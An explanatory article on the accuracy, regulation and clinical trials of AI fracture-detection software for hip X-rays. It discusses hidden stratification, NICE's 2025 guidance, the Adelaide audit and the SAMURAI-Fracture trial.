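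*External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) directly addresses the Adelaide researchers' concern about hidden stratification. The study tested a commercial tool on hip or pelvic X-rays from 642 consecutive trauma patients, and separately analyzed patients with surgical metal, joint disease, old fractures and fractures invisible on X-ray. Overall, the tool had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 86%. It found 95% of femoral neck fractures and 92% of trochanteric fractures, but only 58% of hip socket fractures.

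Specificity was 86% overall but fell to 29% in patients with old fractures. The confidence interval of 13% to 51% suggests that this group had only about 24 people, but even the upper limit is far below 86%. An old break can resemble a new one, so this looks like a mistake in interpreting the bone rather than reliance on metadata. It still matters for hips because people who have broken a bone are more likely to break another. A doctor who saw only the overall specificity would not know that the tool flags most of these patients.

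False alarms do less harm if doctors recognise them. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026), Bonde, Kjærgaard and colleagues asked eight junior doctors to read 246 hip examinations with and without a commercial tool. On its own, the tool had a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of only 73%. With its help, the doctors' average sensitivity rose from 89% to 94%, while their specificity barely changed, from 90% to 91%. They must have rejected many of the tool's false alarms, but they also rejected some of its correct flags, or their sensitivity would have been closer to 99%.

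The doctors in that study knew researchers were measuring their accuracy. During a busy night shift, they might reject fewer false alarms or ignore more correct alerts.

### What health authorities ask for

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (January 2025) allowed the health service in England to use four products for two years while their makers gathered more evidence: BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert. It limited a fifth, qMSK, to research because no study had compared doctors' readings with and without it. The products cover most of the skeleton.

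NICE found 16 relevant studies. Most were retrospective, with separately selected groups of patients with and without fractures. None took place in British urgent care. In some, the reference diagnosis was based partly on the software's output, which makes the software look more accurate than it is.

The committee considered the clinical risk low because a health professional makes the treatment decision and a radiologist or specialist radiographer later reviews the X-ray. This is less reassuring for hips than for, say, fingers, because the final report can take days or weeks, according to the same guidance, and an undisplaced hip fracture can shift in that time.

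The economic analysis also treated hips separately. It assumed that a patient with a missed fracture would suffer only pain before returning two to four weeks later, and that a patient with a false alarm would have unnecessary surgery. The committee rejected both assumptions because a delay can make the injury worse, and doctors would normally order a CT or MRI scan before operating on a doubtful hip. The analysis therefore underestimated the cost of missed hip fractures and overestimated the cost of false alarms, which makes it a poor guide to where a hospital should set its cut-off.

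NICE wants further evidence on accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and bone condition, and on how often the software fails to work. Its priorities do not include accuracy by scanner or department. The bone conditions NICE lists include Paget's disease, which featured in the Adelaide audit, and osteoporosis, which many people who break a hip have. The committee's warning that the products may not suit such patients therefore applies to much of the group whose hip X-rays the software would read.

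The committee suggests that staff interpret the X-ray before seeing the software's answer, so that they don't rely on it too heavily. This should protect their own judgement of the X-ray, but they could still count the same evidence twice if the software's score partly reflected a fall or an urgent order they already knew about.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared almost 200 AI products for medical imaging by 2022, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022). The university says that laws and regulations at the time did not address the risk of unexpected errors in a system with high overall accuracy, and that the professional body for radiologists in Australia and New Zealand was incorporating audits into its standards. The university developed the Adelaide model and helped create the audit, and its account of the rules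 is four years old.

### Trials in hospitals

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues said in their 2022 paper that they next intended to test the Adelaide model in a randomised controlled trial. More than four years later, no result from such a trial appears to be public.

*Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026), an entry in the ISRCTN public trial registry, describes SAMURAI-Fracture, a large English trial of the commercial product RBfracture. The trial covers emergency departments and minor injury units in four hospital trusts around Oxford and Reading. Three groups of sites switch the software on or off each month for six months, with each group's starting setting chosen at random. The planned sample is 45,000 patients with suspected fractures anywhere in the body, excluding a few areas such as the skull. The trial was recruiting in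 February 2026 and should finish at the end of December.

The main outcome is the share of patients for whom a wrong diagnosis leads to unnecessary contact with the health service, such as a repeat visit, an extra scan or a late referral. This is closer to what matters for patients than an AUC. The researchers will also count missed fractures and patients called back to hospital.

Each site alternates between months with the software on and months with it off, so the same scanners and departments contribute to both sides of the comparison. If patients fare better in the months when the software is on, the benefit is probably real at those hospitals, even if the software partly relies on shortcuts. But the trial can't show whether the benefit would last after a change of scanner or a new system for prioritising orders. Staff may also learn from the software and read films better during the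 months when it is off, which would make its effect look smaller.

The researchers plan to report sensitivity and specificity by body region, fracture type, age, ethnicity and other illnesses, but not by scanner. They also plan to share the images and metadata with other researchers. If the metadata include the scanner and department, someone could repeat the Mount Sinai matching test on a product in clinical use. ISRCTN lists the software's manufacturer, Radiobotics, as the trial's funder, so an independent analysis would be especially useful.

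Veeva's *Assessing AI Supported Fracture Detection in Emergency Care Units* describes a second randomised trial, which compares diagnosis with and without AI assistance in several countries. Like the first, it covers fractures in general.

None of these studies describes a patient who was harmed because a hip fracture model relied on metadata. The Mount Sinai and Adelaide studies could not have found one, because both teams ran their models on stored films after doctors had treated the patients. In a hospital that uses such software, a fracture it missed because the X-ray was ordered as routine would look like any other missed fracture. Staff would notice the pattern only if they recorded the software's errors by order priority, department and scanner, and followed up the patients it had cleared.
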